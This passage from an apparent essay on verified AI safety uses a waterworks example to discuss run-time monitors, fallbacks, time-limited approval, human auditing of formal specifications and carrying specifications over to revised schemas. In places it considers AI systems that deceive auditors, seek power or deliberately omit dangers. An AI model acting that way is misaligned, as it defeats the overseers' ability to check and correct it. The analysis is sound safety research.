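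Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced a systematic way to build such a monitor in *ModelPlex* (2014). The method starts with a model that engineers have already proved safe and derives from it a condition that successive observations must satisfy. The waterworks tank is simple enough that we can derive its condition by hand.

Let $x$ be the water level in centimetres, and let $u$ be 1 if the pump is on and 0 if it is off. In one step the pump adds some amount $r$ between 0 and 7 cm, and the town draws off some amount $w$. The next level is then

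$$x^{+} = x + r u - w, \qquad 0 \le r \le 7, \quad w \ge 0.$$

As before, the controller may pump only when $x \le 83$, which keeps the level at or below 90 cm. The monitor then takes four steps:

1. *State what agreement means.* Two successive readings agree with the model if some permitted values of $r$ and $w$ lead from one to the other:
$$\exists r\, \exists w\; \big(0 \le r \le 7 \;\wedge\; w \ge 0 \;\wedge\; x^{+} = x + r u - w\big).$$
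2. *Eliminate whatever the sensors can't see.* Nobody measures $r$ or $w$. Algebra removes them and leaves $x^{+} \le x + 7u$. In ModelPlex a theorem prover carries out this step, so the condition comes with a proof that it matches the model.
3. *Check it live.* After each step the monitor inserts the two readings and the pump command. It also checks each new command before the pump receives it, and rejects any order to pump above 83 cm.
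4. *Switch if a check fails.* A simple, verified fallback controller takes over, which here turns the pump off.

As long as every check succeeds, the observed levels follow a path the model allows, so the safety theorem applies to them. The monitor can also detect things that the model doesn't represent. If the level rises from 60 to 62 cm with the pump off, the monitor raises an alarm, whether the cause is rain or a burst pipe.

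An alarm can still come too late. If a faulty pump adds 10 cm in one step, the level can go from 82 to 92 cm before the monitor has a second reading to compare. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a look-ahead check that allows for a limited disturbance. Here the engineers could forbid pumping above 80 cm, so that a faulty step of up to 10 cm would still leave the level at or below 90 cm.

The condition must also allow for sensor error. If each reading can be off by 1 cm in either direction, the condition has to become $x^{+} \le x + 7u + 2$ to avoid false alarms. Water could then seep in at 2 cm per step without violating the condition. Comparing readings three steps apart would reveal the leak if the pump was off and nobody drew any water, because the water would have risen 6 cm while the allowance for sensor error was still 2 cm. Comparing readings further apart catches slower leaks but takes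 more time.

Probabilities make monitoring harder still, because one observation rarely contradicts a probability. Suppose the model implies that nitrate alarms occur on at most 1 per cent of days. One alarm does not contradict this. If the days were independent, five alarms in 30 days would have a probability of about one in 86,000, so the engineers should conclude that something is wrong. But no monitor can check directly that a disaster has a probability below one in a million per month, because it would have to wait for the disaster to happen.

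### Fallbacks and time limits

A fallback depends on its own model, which should assume less than the main one. For example, turning off the pump works for an overfull tank, but not if the pump has jammed on. Engineers could add a drain that opens without power, so that the fallback doesn't need a working pump switch.

Dalrymple and colleagues work through this arrangement for a self-driving car. The world model describes a set of scenarios, including other road users, the weather, the time of day and the car's own parts, in which the car has to obey a full "rulebook". Monitors check whether the assumed conditions still hold, and if they don't, a backup system takes over. The backup has to satisfy only a smaller set of core safety rules, but under weaker assumptions about the surroundings. They want the switch to be predictive, which matters a great deal at speed. If the proof assumes that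 the car can see 100 metres ahead, the backup should start slowing the car as fog thickens, before visibility falls below that distance.

They stress that switching a system off may itself be dangerous, because a car at speed still needs a driver of some kind and a town still needs water pressure. For the waterworks, the fallback might be to return to the doses operators used before the AI was installed.

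The time-limited approval that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest covers some of what monitors miss, because it expires even if every reading looks normal. Unless the approval is renewed, the AI system shuts down or moves to a safe mode. *A list of core AI safety problems* recommends such a timer in place of an off-switch. The timer gives people regular chances to change course, and an AI has less to gain from acquiring power if the benefits must come before the term ends. Dalrymple's condition is that the specification must be good enough to leave most people physically and mentally able to make the decision.

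The timer helps only if someone has learned something new by the time it runs out. If a contaminant causes cancer after ten years, the utility will renew a 30-day approval about 120 times, each time with the same proof from the same model, before the first patients fall ill.

### Which missing things leave a trace

A monitor derived from the model can check only the variables in that model. The condition for the tank uses only $x$, $x^{+}$ and $u$, and a larger monitor for the waterworks would cover lead, nitrate, chromium, flow and pressure. If the unlisted by-product X changes none of these, every check will pass even while residents fall ill.

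A monitor can catch a missing entity only if the entity changes a sensor reading by more than the model allows for, and early enough for the fallback to help. The table applies this test to the verified systems and the waterworks.

| What the model lacks | What it changes | Would a monitor notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Rain that enters the tank | The level rises with the pump off | Yes, within a few steps |
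| Bacteria that use up chlorine | Chlorine falls faster than predicted | Yes, if the model predicts chlorine closely |
| A Wi-Fi key's effect on the packet counter | Numbers repeat | Yes, if it watches the counter |
| A server's working memory | The server crashes | Only when it crashes |
| A processor's caches | How long programs take | Not from anything in the kernel's model |
| By-product X | The health of residents | No |

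The Wi-Fi flaw is the most instructive example in the table. The encryption proofs rested on an explicit condition, and software can easily check that a counter never goes backwards. A monitor for that one assumption would have needed no knowledge of the handshake. Engineers can build a similar monitor for any assumption they have written down and can measure.

A monitor can catch an effect only if it exceeds what the model allows, which conflicts with sound abstraction. If engineers loosen the tank's model to allow for unlisted inflows of up to 5 cm per step, a monitor derived from it will ignore any unexplained inflow up to that size. Human behaviour is the extreme case. If the model permits people to do anything on a list, the monitor will never flag a choice from that list, however strange. Engineers can avoid this by keeping two models, a loose one for the proof and a stricter one used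 only to raise alarms. A mistake in the stricter model would then cause false alarms or missed warnings without invalidating the proof.

They can go further and use an anomaly detector that doesn't depend on the schema. It learns what normal data look like and reports departures from that. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann lists detecting safety-relevant anomalies as one aim of run-time monitoring, though she ties it to the mathematical model of the environment. A broader detector for the waterworks could use complaints about taste, visits to doctors, or a water sample's absorption of light at 200 wavelengths. If X absorbs light at any of those wavelengths, the detector may flag it, even though nobody has listed X as a contaminant.

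The drawback is false alarms. If the detector tests each wavelength once a day and each test has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, the utility will get about 73 false alarms a year. If something like X appears once in ten years and the detector catches it nine times out of ten, only about one alarm in 800 will be real, and operators will soon stop taking them seriously. To cut false alarms to one a year, the utility would have to raise the threshold from 3.1 to 4.2 standard deviations, assuming the noise follows a bell curve. A contaminant would then have to leave a trace about a third larger to set off an alarm. That would be a good trade-off if the noise did follow a bell curve, but it is unlikely to follow one because real water changes with the seasons and after storms.

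This sort of alarm also doesn't identify its cause. When the tank's monitor fails a check, operators know there is more water than the pump can account for, but a strange reading at one wavelength might come from X, autumn leaves or a dirty lens. Someone has to take samples to find the cause, and until then the utility has to choose between running on the fallback and trusting a proof that may no longer apply to its water.

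## Whether people can audit a model and notice what is missing

A monitor derived from the waterworks model can't detect by-product X, so the best time to find X is before deployment, while people are auditing the model. Dalrymple's approach depends on this audit because he expects a very capable AI's plans to be too complicated for anyone to check. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, he hopes that a team of people can instead check the specification and the ontology (roughly what a schema declares), because "scientific principles and requirements are vastly simpler than engineering blueprints".

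Dalrymple also expects an audit to be harder to fool than the usual supervision. Developers often train an AI on people's ratings of its output, which rewards anything that looks good, including a convincing deception. A planner that must satisfy a fixed specification gains nothing by impressing the auditors. Dalrymple would show people simulated consequences only to help them spot safety properties that the drafters forgot. This argument covers the planner but not the AI systems that help write the specification. If developers trained those systems on human approval, the systems may have learned to write specifications that merely look right.

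### How much people have to understand

The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, from the Open Agency Architecture post, sets the standard for the audit. In it, davidad supposes that developers can train a purely descriptive world model that covers enough of the critical processes, accurately enough, to help end the period of acute danger from AI. He also supposes that a group of people can fully understand this model, in the way people understand existing science.

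Auditing a model doesn't require one person to understand all of it, just as nobody understands all of science. A hydraulic engineer could check the part that covers pipes, and a toxicologist the part that covers contaminants. But somebody also has to understand how the parts affect each other. The Wi-Fi flaw went unnoticed because experts had analysed two parts separately, and each was sound on its own.

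The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is a companion hypothesis about the specification ("deontic" means "about what is permitted"). According to it, people can understand some set of features of a course of events such that an existential catastrophe is unlikely if all the features stay close to zero. For the waterworks, one feature might be the amount by which lead exceeds its limit. The hypothesis therefore assumes that this set leaves out nothing important.

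Both hypotheses allow designers to discard anything the AI has learned that people can't understand. Suppose a neural network trained on the town's records forecasts more hospital admissions after high treatment doses in autumn, when leaves fall into the reservoir. The forecast depends on an internal quantity that chemists have no name for, so the engineers leave it out of the readable model.

If the readable model includes hospital admissions, the engineers can allow for the loss by widening the model's range of forecasts until it covers the network's range. The AI may then have to use lower doses, which would make it less useful but no less safe. If the model has no term for admissions or for anything else that X affects, the engineers have no range to widen and have discarded their only evidence of X.

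It would be better to keep the network as a check on the readable model. If the network consistently forecasts admissions better, the readable model is probably missing something, though the comparison doesn't show what. davidad lists finding gaps between human and machine-learned ontologies as a relevant line of research.

### How well people read formal specifications

Auditors also have to understand correctly what the model and the specification do contain. The specifications envisaged in ARIA's programme include statements in *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misunderstand linear temporal logic, the best-known version. Two of them had attended a talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither he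 nor his audience noticed.

The researchers used a first round with 90 students to collect questions and likely misconceptions. In three later rounds, participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

| Participants | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing them |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on an applied logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met the logic before | 15% | 28% |
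| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing was to leave out "always". Suppose an engineer wants the pump to stop whenever lead is high, and writes

$$\text{LeadHigh} \rightarrow \text{next}(\text{PumpOff}).$$

Without an "always" in front, this formula applies only to the first moment, so any system that starts with clean water satisfies it, whatever happens later. An auditor who knows what the engineer meant may read the missing word into the formula without noticing.

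Readers had trouble with "until." Formally, "the valve stays shut until the water tests clean" also means that the water will eventually test clean. About half of the 57 students missed this, as did two of the researchers.

Auditing a specification is harder than translating it, because a safe specification has to rule out every bad outcome. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested a task closer to auditing. They recruited 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, and taught them a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each participant then saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic that handles measured quantities. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win and, if not,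 whether this was because no plan could meet it or because some plans that met it would lose.

Participants answered 45 per cent correctly on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards that answer and were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. Auditors who did the same with a safety specification would tend to miss the dangerous cases.

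Showing participants English text or a decision tree instead of the raw formula made no significant difference, and neither did the formula's length, though no formula had more than 49 symbols. Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether active learning, a standard teaching method, would improve people's accuracy. Average accuracy was 65 per cent, with no significant difference between people who had active learning, people who also got feedback, and people who had neither. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested 86 programmers on statements about what a piece of code guarantees, some with explanatory comments. It found that they judged the statements poorly and were overconfident. The experiment limited the number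 of functions they judged because people in a pilot study began to lose attention after ten.

These experiments don't measure how well professional auditors would do. Most of the capture-the-flag players came from the general public and worked without tools, whereas an auditor of a water supply could have training, software and several months. Still, Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications, and it is worrying that none had tested this on anyone except the authors.

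They also review earlier experiments with computer scientists trained in the specification language Z. When a specification referred to things in the real world, the computer scientists reasoned informally about those things instead of following the logic. An auditor of the waterworks could easily read "Contaminant" as everything that can spoil water, although in the model the word covers only lead, nitrate and chromium.

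Better working methods seem to help. In *AuXSpec* (2026), one of the researchers compared 300 formal reference problems, part by part, with their English descriptions. The researcher could record an error only with a test case that exposed it and a corrected version that passed the existing tests. This review found errors in 21 problems, and a proof of correctness exposed one more. The method guards against false reports of errors, but nobody knows how many errors the reviewer missed.

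### Checking a statement and noticing an omission

All of these studies test whether people can judge a statement they are shown. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing mathematics in the proof language Lean, defines this task exactly. The reviewer receives an informal claim, the formal statement meant to express it, and the definitions that statement depends on. The reviewer then decides whether the formal statement matches the claim and, if it doesn't, explains how they differ.

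Some omissions show up in such a comparison. If the overseers asked that nobody in the town drink unsafe water, a careful reviewer should notice that the formal version covers only households. The child at the school fountain falls under "nobody" but not under Household. The comparison doesn't reveal the omission of by-product X, because the overseers' request doesn't mention it either, so the reviewer correctly approves the two versions as matching.

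To notice X, someone has to think of a kind of thing that no document in the audit mentions. None of these experiments tested whether people can do this. The capture-the-flag study gives some reason to expect people to find it difficult, since its participants could see every player and flag on the grid and still often overlooked losses that a specification allowed.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited a published set of programming problems that researchers had formalised in Lean. Many of the errors came from peculiarities of Lean. Among errors of meaning, reviewers found 21 problems whose formal statement misinterpreted the description and only four that lacked a clause for an unusual case. Omissions may be rarer in this material because each description already contains most of what a specification needs, or reviewers, human or machine, may find them harder to notice.

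### Turning intent into a specification

Reviewers need to compare a formal statement with something, ideally with what a person intended. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes the problem of translating what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check. In his example, a user asks to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every repeated number. Only the user knows which, and Lahiri argues that only the user can finally settle whether a specification is correct.

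Tests can settle part of it. Suppose people have approved a set of examples, each with an input and an acceptable output. A specification is sound, in Lahiri's sense, if it accepts all of them. (This is a different use of the word from "sound abstraction".) A program then alters the outputs to make them wrong and measures

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{altered outputs that the specification rejects}}{\text{all altered outputs}}.$$

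This method found an error that people had missed. Expert reviewers had labeled as "strong" a specification for a program that lists the elements two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, but it didn't require the result to contain all the shared elements. A program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

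The waterworks specification has a similar fault. It limits only the concentrations of contaminants, so a controller that cuts off water to the whole town will satisfy it if the model records zero contamination when no water flows. Suppose engineers take 100 acceptable histories of the town and make two altered versions of each, one with too much lead and one with no water. The specification rejects all the histories with lead but none of those without water, so its completeness is 50 per cent. If the engineers then add a minimum flow requirement, completeness rises to 100 per cent.

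The specification could still get this perfect score without covering X. The histories have entries for lead and flow but none for X, so no alteration can introduce it. The score depends on which mistakes the testers thought of and could write down in the schema.

Lahiri also describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. In one study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time with TiCoder and 40 per cent without it. The study was small and used short programs, and Lahiri lists real software, with its side effects and many interacting parts, as an open problem. Even so, people may find it easier to judge a concrete case than a formula, and Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs beside a specification for a similar reason.

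The same technique could expose a difference in interpretation, such as whether "that household's water" means water at the property boundary or at the kitchen tap. This would require at least one candidate model that records both places. If every candidate has a single figure per household, the candidates can't differ on water at the tap, and nobody will be asked about it.

### Which aids can reveal a missing kind

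Other tools check formal statements against intentions. In *claimcheck* (Amster, 2026), one language model translates a formal statement back into English without seeing the original requirement, and a second compares the translation with the requirement. The translator can't fill a gap with what the user must have meant, which is the mistake an auditor makes when she supplies a missing "always". But the translation can contain only what is in the formal statement. *ProofPatch* (2026) reviews older techniques, including model finders, which produce examples that satisfy a specification, and vacuity detection, which looks for properties that hold trivially, such as a rule about high lead levels in a model where lead is never high.

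The Open Agency Architecture's adversarial modellers look for surprising events that the model permits. They might find, for example, that it allows water to flow uphill with the pumps off. Correcting this would improve the model, but this kind of error usually doesn't compromise safety, because a sound abstraction may allow things that can't happen. The dangerous error is to rule out something that can happen, and a list of the events the model permits won't include the one it wrongly rules out.

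A surprising example can still point to a missing kind if it leaves something unexplained. Suppose the model shows the treatment chemical being used up in the reservoir, with nothing forming in its place. A chemist might ask what the chemical had turned into, and the answer would lead to X. An engineer might see nothing odd. The example would also have to show how much of the chemical remains, which a simpler model might not track.

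The adversarial elicitors search for outcomes that people would reject. They could reveal the town without water or, if the model includes schools, the child at the fountain. Dalrymple's simulated consequences work similarly. In both cases, a computer generates the outcomes from the world model, so people see only what the model can describe. A simulation of the town with X in its water would show healthy residents.

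Records of real accidents don't have this limitation. Engineers could try to enter every reported case of poisoning by drinking water into the model. If a case involved a by-product like X, they would find no heading for it. This test takes little effort and directly reveals missing kinds, but only those that have already hurt someone and been identified.

The 2026 Safeguarded AI thesis calls for a wider range of tools that have yet to be finished. Ammann wants auditing tools that bring out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and elicitation tools for knowledge that is tacit, partial or spread over several groups of people. Elicitation seems more promising for finding kinds of things missing from a model, because people can report what they know without reading temporal logic. A plumber knows which streets have old lead pipes, for example, and a doctor knows which complaints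 are becoming more common.

| Aid | Helps people check a written statement | Can reveal a kind that the schema lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Translation back into English | Yes | No |
| Altered histories and counterexamples | Yes | No |
| Events that the model permits but people find surprising | Yes | Occasionally, if an expert notices a loose end |
| Outcomes that meet the specification but people would reject | Yes | No, though they can show that the specification ignores a kind the model has |
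| Records of past accidents | In part | Yes, if the accident has already happened somewhere |
| Interviews with people in different jobs | Yes | Yes, if one of them knows about it |

### The comparison with code review

In a discussion under his post, davidad responds to the objection that people are bad at evaluating formal statements, even ones only a few hundred lines long. He hopes the best formal descriptions will turn out to be surprisingly short. He also cites Google's software, which is highly reliable and has several billion lines, each reviewed by at least three people.

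The comparison with software companies shows that a large organisation can divide an enormous reviewing job among many people. It is weaker evidence that review makes the result safe, because these companies also run tests, release changes to a few users first, and withdraw changes that cause trouble. Much of their reliability comes from correcting faults found in use. The overseers of a powerful AI can correct minor faults this way, but not when the world model leaves out a kind of thing and the omission causes a catastrophe the first time it matters.

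Having three reviewers also helps less if they make the same mistakes. Three reviewers who each overlook half of all errors, independently of one another, will together miss one error in eight. But a second and third reviewer add almost nothing if all three share a misconception, such as the idea that "always" can be left unstated. The same is true of three water engineers who learned which substances to worry about from the same textbooks.

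davidad could reply that a specification would be far shorter than Google's code, so auditors could spend much more time on each line. This should improve the checking of written statements. Its effect on omissions is less certain, because a missing kind has no line of its own to spend time on.

He also compares formal specifications to laws, which have defined definitely bad things more and more exactly and, he thinks, have done much to reduce them. This comparison is fairer, since legislators also have to name what they forbid. But they often add a substance to a list only after it has harmed people.

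### Whether an AI assistant can find the gap

davidad's last ground for hope is that AI assistants can help people understand formal descriptions, though he warns that reading an assistant's account can't replace understanding the description itself. Recent studies support both the hope and the warning. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, or *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces* (2026) for short, found that language models were good at flagging specifications that might contain errors but unreliable as final judges. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), people judged 16 of 74 formal statements faithful that an automatic test had rejected, whereas the statements it accepted were almost always faithful. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026), an expert checked 30 edits that a system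 had made to a specification and found that five had introduced false claims.

An assistant may also repeat the flaw it is supposed to find. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave three language models a requirement and a program that failed to meet it, and asked for a specification. A specification that followed the requirement would have exposed the fault, but each model wrote one in only about a quarter of cases. Syntax errors explain some of the failures, but only a third to a half of the specifications without such errors were correct. An assistant that drafts a specification from an existing world model could similarly copy that model's omissions.

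Whether an assistant can reveal a gap in the schema depends on what people ask it to do. If it searches for counterexamples in the world model, it can't produce X, however capable it is, because every counterexample is a state of the model and X isn't in the model. If people ask it in ordinary language what else in the water could make residents ill, it can draw on everything it has read. That includes far more chemistry than most water engineers have read, some of it about the by-products of water treatment. Such an assistant doesn't strictly share the auditors' schema, even if it helped to write that schema.

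The assistant would probably return a long list, and people would have to decide which items belong in the model. They would also have to trust the assistant not to leave anything out on purpose. Ammann writes that the programme assumes AI can help substantially without anyone trusting it blindly, but she lists as an open question how much help people can safely take from it.

One way to judge such a list is to have two teams draw up lists separately and compare them. If the teams work independently and find $n_1$ and $n_2$ dangers, with $m$ on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is

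$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Biologists use this formula to estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them and fishing again. Suppose one team lists 40 dangers and another lists 30, with 24 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four are missing from both lists.

The estimate is too low if the teams tend to think of the same things. With 29 dangers in common instead of 24, the formula gives a total of about 41, the number the teams have already found, so almost nothing would appear to be missing. Two copies of the same AI would probably overlap in this way, as would two AIs trained on much the same text. It would be better for chemists to start from the substances in the reservoir and doctors from their patients' symptoms. Both lists would still omit X if the chemists didn't know about the reaction and the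 doctors mistook the illness for something else.

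## Carrying a specification over to a revised schema

Suppose an audit finds a fault in the schema. Chemists point out that "chromium" covers both trivalent chromium, which is fairly harmless, and hexavalent chromium, which is toxic. The engineers replace the term with two new ones, which makes the world model more accurate. But the safety specification still sets a limit for "chromium", a term that the new schema doesn't contain.

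davidad foresaw this rebasing problem in the Open Agency Architecture. He proposes keeping people's preferences in a separate version-control system, and notes that preferences may depend on one another in different ways from causes and effects. Comparing edits line by line isn't enough, because redefining a term can change the meaning of a sentence that nobody has edited.

Rebasing a specification requires a *schema map*, a rule for interpreting each term of the old schema in the new one. Once engineers have a map, they can translate the specification, convert the old records, and check whether the old proof still applies. Mathematicians have worked out these three steps in detail, but choosing the map is harder.

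### Three readings of one limit

Suppose the old limit was 50 micrograms of chromium per litre of water. (The limits and readings in this example are illustrative, since real limits differ between countries and change over time.) The new schema records two quantities for each household and day, $\text{Cr}_3$ for the trivalent form and $\text{Cr}_6$ for the hexavalent form, both in the same unit as the old limit. Engineers could carry the old limit over in at least three ways.

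| Reading | New condition | What replaces "chromium" | 48 trivalent, 5 hexavalent | 25 trivalent, 15 hexavalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The sum is at most 50 | $\text{Cr}_3 + \text{Cr}_6$ | Fails (53) | Passes (40) |
| B | Each form is at most 50 | $\max(\text{Cr}_3, \text{Cr}_6)$ | Passes (48) | Passes (25) |
| C | The hexavalent form is at most 10 | $5 \times \text{Cr}_6$ | Passes (25) | Fails (75) |

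Each entry in the third column is a schema map for the old term. Substituting it for that term in "chromium ≤ 50" gives the condition in the second column.

Readings A and C are both defensible. Reading A keeps the old term's meaning, which was every atom of chromium in the water, and matches what the laboratory used to measure. Reading C keeps the limit's purpose, if the overseers set it because they feared poisoning. Reading B is hard to defend, but the town gets it by default, because the old specification covers every contaminant on the list and an engineer who splits one entry into two may copy its limit to both. The water could then contain 100 micrograms of chromium per litre, twice the old limit.

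### The satisfaction condition

Computer scientists needed a general theory of such maps because they build large software specifications from smaller ones, which often use different vocabularies. Goguen and Burstall gave one that applies to many logics in *Institutions* (1992). An *institution*, their abstract description of a logical system, consists of signatures, the sentences and structures for each signature, and a relation that determines which sentences are true in which structures.

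A map $\sigma$ from an old signature to a new one works in two directions. It translates each old sentence $\varphi$ into a new sentence $\sigma(\varphi)$. It also turns each new structure $M'$ into an old one, written $M'|_\sigma$, by using the map to work out what every old term refers to. The *satisfaction condition* requires the two to agree:

$$M' \models \sigma(\varphi) \quad\text{if and only if}\quad M'|_\sigma \models \varphi.$$

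The translated sentence holds in the new structure exactly when the original sentence holds in that structure as read through the map. Goguen and Burstall summarize this as "Truth is invariant under change of notation."

If a household has 48 micrograms of trivalent chromium and 5 of hexavalent, the old structure has a chromium level of 53 under reading A, so "chromium ≤ 50" and its translation, "48 + 5 ≤ 50", are both false. Under C, the level is 25, and the old sentence and its translation are both true. The condition holds for A, B and C, so it can't help anyone choose between them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory* notes that two signatures may have several maps between them, or none.

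(The simplest maps send each symbol to another symbol. A map that sends a symbol to a compound expression, such as a sum, is a *derivor*, which Goguen and Burstall mention as a variant for equational logic.)

The condition does rule out translating the same term inconsistently. Suppose one engineer translates "chromium" in the limit as the sum, and another translates it in an alarm rule as the hexavalent form. No single map produces both translations, so there may be no old structure in which the two original sentences have the truth values of their translations. Software can enforce this consistency by applying one map everywhere.

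### Reusing an old proof

The satisfaction condition also shows when a proof about the old specification still applies. Suppose the engineers proved that a set of assumptions $E$ about the waterworks implies Safe. They can reuse the proof as follows:

1. Translate each assumption in $E$ into the new schema, and prove the translations in the new world model.
2. By the satisfaction condition, every structure the new model allows satisfies $E$ when read in the old terms.
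3. By the old proof, it therefore satisfies Safe in the old terms.
4. By the satisfaction condition again, it satisfies the translation of Safe in the new terms.

The second step uses the condition from left to right and the fourth uses it from right to left. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics consider the full condition too strong and would keep only one direction, but this argument depends on both.

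By Goguen and Burstall's *Presentation Lemma*, only the assumptions need new proofs, because everything that follows from them carries over automatically. If a million-line proof rests on 20 assumptions, the engineers only have to check those 20.

Suppose one of these assumptions is that chromium levels never rise between the treatment plant and the tap. Chlorine, which many utilities add as a disinfectant, can turn trivalent chromium into hexavalent. Water that leaves the plant with 25 micrograms of trivalent and 5 of hexavalent chromium could in the worst case arrive with 30 of hexavalent and none of trivalent. The assumption remains true under reading A, since the total stays at 30. It is false under B, because the larger of the two amounts rises from 25 to 30, and under C, because $5 \times \text{Cr}_6$ rises from 25 to 150. The old proof therefore carries over only under A, which gives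 engineers who want to avoid writing a new proof a reason to choose A whether or not it is what the overseers want. Software that ranks maps by how many old proofs they preserve would also rank A highest.

The same reasoning extends to specifications that limit a probability. A probability distribution $P'$ over new structures gives a distribution $P'|_\sigma$ over old ones, and

$$P'(\sigma(\varphi)) = P'|_\sigma(\varphi).$$

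If every distribution that the new world model allows maps to one that the old model allowed, then any bound proved in the old model holds for the translated specification. This means the old model has to be a sound abstraction of the new one, which is likely if the engineers only added detail but less likely if they revised the model because something happened that the old one had ruled out.

Proofs don't necessarily carry over in the opposite direction, from the revised schema to the old one. In the earlier example, two departments listed the same standby pump as P7 and P12. If engineers correct the schema by mapping both names to a single pump, "P7 = P12" becomes the trivial truth that the pump is identical to itself, but nobody could have proved the original sentence in the old schema.

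### Adding, splitting, merging and deleting kinds

Most revisions combine four kinds of change, and the table shows how each affects an old proof. The entries apply when engineers check the translated assumptions as described above.

| Change | Example | When the old proof carries over | What can go wrong even if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a kind | By-product | The old assumptions are still true | The specification doesn't cover the new kind |
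| Split a kind | Reservoir becomes Covered Tank and Open Basin | The assumptions are true of both new kinds | The translation may keep the old reference but lose the purpose, as with chromium |
| Merge two kinds | Household and School become Premises | The assumptions are true of all premises | A limit meant for homes may be too loose for schools |
| Delete a kind | Pump | Neither the specification nor the assumptions mention it | Later specifications can't refer to it |

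Goguen and Burstall call the addition of new kinds or operations an *enrichment* and say that it raises no deep logical problems. That is true, but it also makes additions dangerous for a safety specification. Suppose chemists discover by-product X and the engineers add By-product as a separate kind. Every old sentence keeps its wording and its truth value, and if X doesn't affect the quantities in the old assumptions, the old proof carries over too. No error prompts anyone to ask whether "every contaminant" should now include by-products. Developers could prevent this by requiring people to decide, for each new kind, which parts of the specification should cover it before the revision is complete.

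Splitting a kind can give better protection. When the waterworks operators began to draw from an open basin and entered it as a Reservoir, the old proof still used contamination rates from covered tanks. If the engineers now split the kind and translate "reservoir" as "covered tank or open basin", the assumption about contamination rates becomes false and the proof fails, as it should. If they translate it as "covered tank" alone, that assumption is true, but the assumption that all the town's water comes from reservoirs becomes false. The proof needs both assumptions, so it fails under either translation.

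Merging can make old assumptions contradictory. Suppose the town has 30,000 households and 12 schools, and the map sends both kinds to Premises. In the old terms, every building is then both a household and a school, so the two counts should be equal, which contradicts the original figures. Any proof that relied on those counts no longer works. The engineers could avoid this by recording what each building is for and translating "every household" as "every premises that people live in".

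Deleting part of a schema leaves some old sentences without an obvious translation. If engineers remove nitrate from the model because a new filter takes it out of the water, they can drop the nitrate limit openly, or they can keep it and map the old term "nitrate" to the number zero. This second map is legitimate, but it reduces the requirement to the statement that zero is below the limit. A proof checker will accept this, and the specification will appear to protect people from nitrate even if the filter breaks.

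### Moving the old records

A revised model also needs data, and most of the town's records are in the old form. Spivak (2010), in *Functorial Data Migration*, shows how a schema map determines ways to convert the records. His schemas are diagrams in which each table is a point and each column is an arrow from one table to another. The designer can also declare that two routes through the diagram must give the same result. For example, an employee's manager must work in the employee's own department. These equations are evidence of what the designer meant, and a schema map must preserve them, which rules out some bad maps.

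Spivak's main example has two tables in the old schema. One lists three people with their social security numbers, and the other lists four people with their salaries. The map sends both to a single table with columns for name, number and salary. This gives three conversions, called *functors* because they preserve the structure of the data:

| Conversion | Direction | What it does | Result in Spivak's example |
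|---|---|---|---|
| Pullback, $\Delta$ | New form to old | Copies each old column from the matching new one | Splits the single table into two |
| Right pushforward, $\Pi$ | Old form to new | Joins records that agree on the columns they share | Two rows, for the two names on both lists |
| Left pushforward, $\Sigma$ | Old form to new | Keeps all the records and fills gaps with placeholders | Seven rows, with the same two names appearing twice |

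*Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018) gives a mnemonic for each. The most useful is that $\Delta$ will "duplicate or destroy" tables or columns.

Either pushforward can give the waterworks the wrong number of pumps. Suppose each department's list gives the station and maker of each pump, and the new schema has one table for all pumps. The left pushforward turns P7 and P12 into two pumps, which repeats the error that made the old model unfaithful. The right pushforward joins them into one, which is correct in this case. But if a station has two pumps from the same maker and both are on both lists, the join pairs each of the two entries on one list with each of the two on the other and produces four pumps. Someone has to visit the station to count them.

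The two pushforwards also differ in how well they preserve evidence of harm. *Database queries and constraints via lifting problems* (2012) shows that searches for a pattern, such as any household with too much lead, carry over well along the pullback and the left pushforward, but it gives no such result for the right pushforward. The right pushforward can join two lists, and if a household with too much lead is on only one of them, the joined table omits it and the evidence of the violation is lost.

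The chromium example requires a schema that supports arithmetic. Spivak notes that a schema can include a column that is the sum of two others, as in a spreadsheet, and *Algebraic Databases* (2016) develops migration for schemas with data types such as numbers. Suppose the laboratory once recorded 40 micrograms of chromium in a household's water. Under reading A, a left pushforward puts a placeholder in each of the two new columns and requires the placeholders to add up to 40, so the hexavalent level could be anything from 0 to 40. Many years of records that satisfied the old limit show that the town satisfied A, but they show whether it satisfied C only for days when the total was 10 or less.

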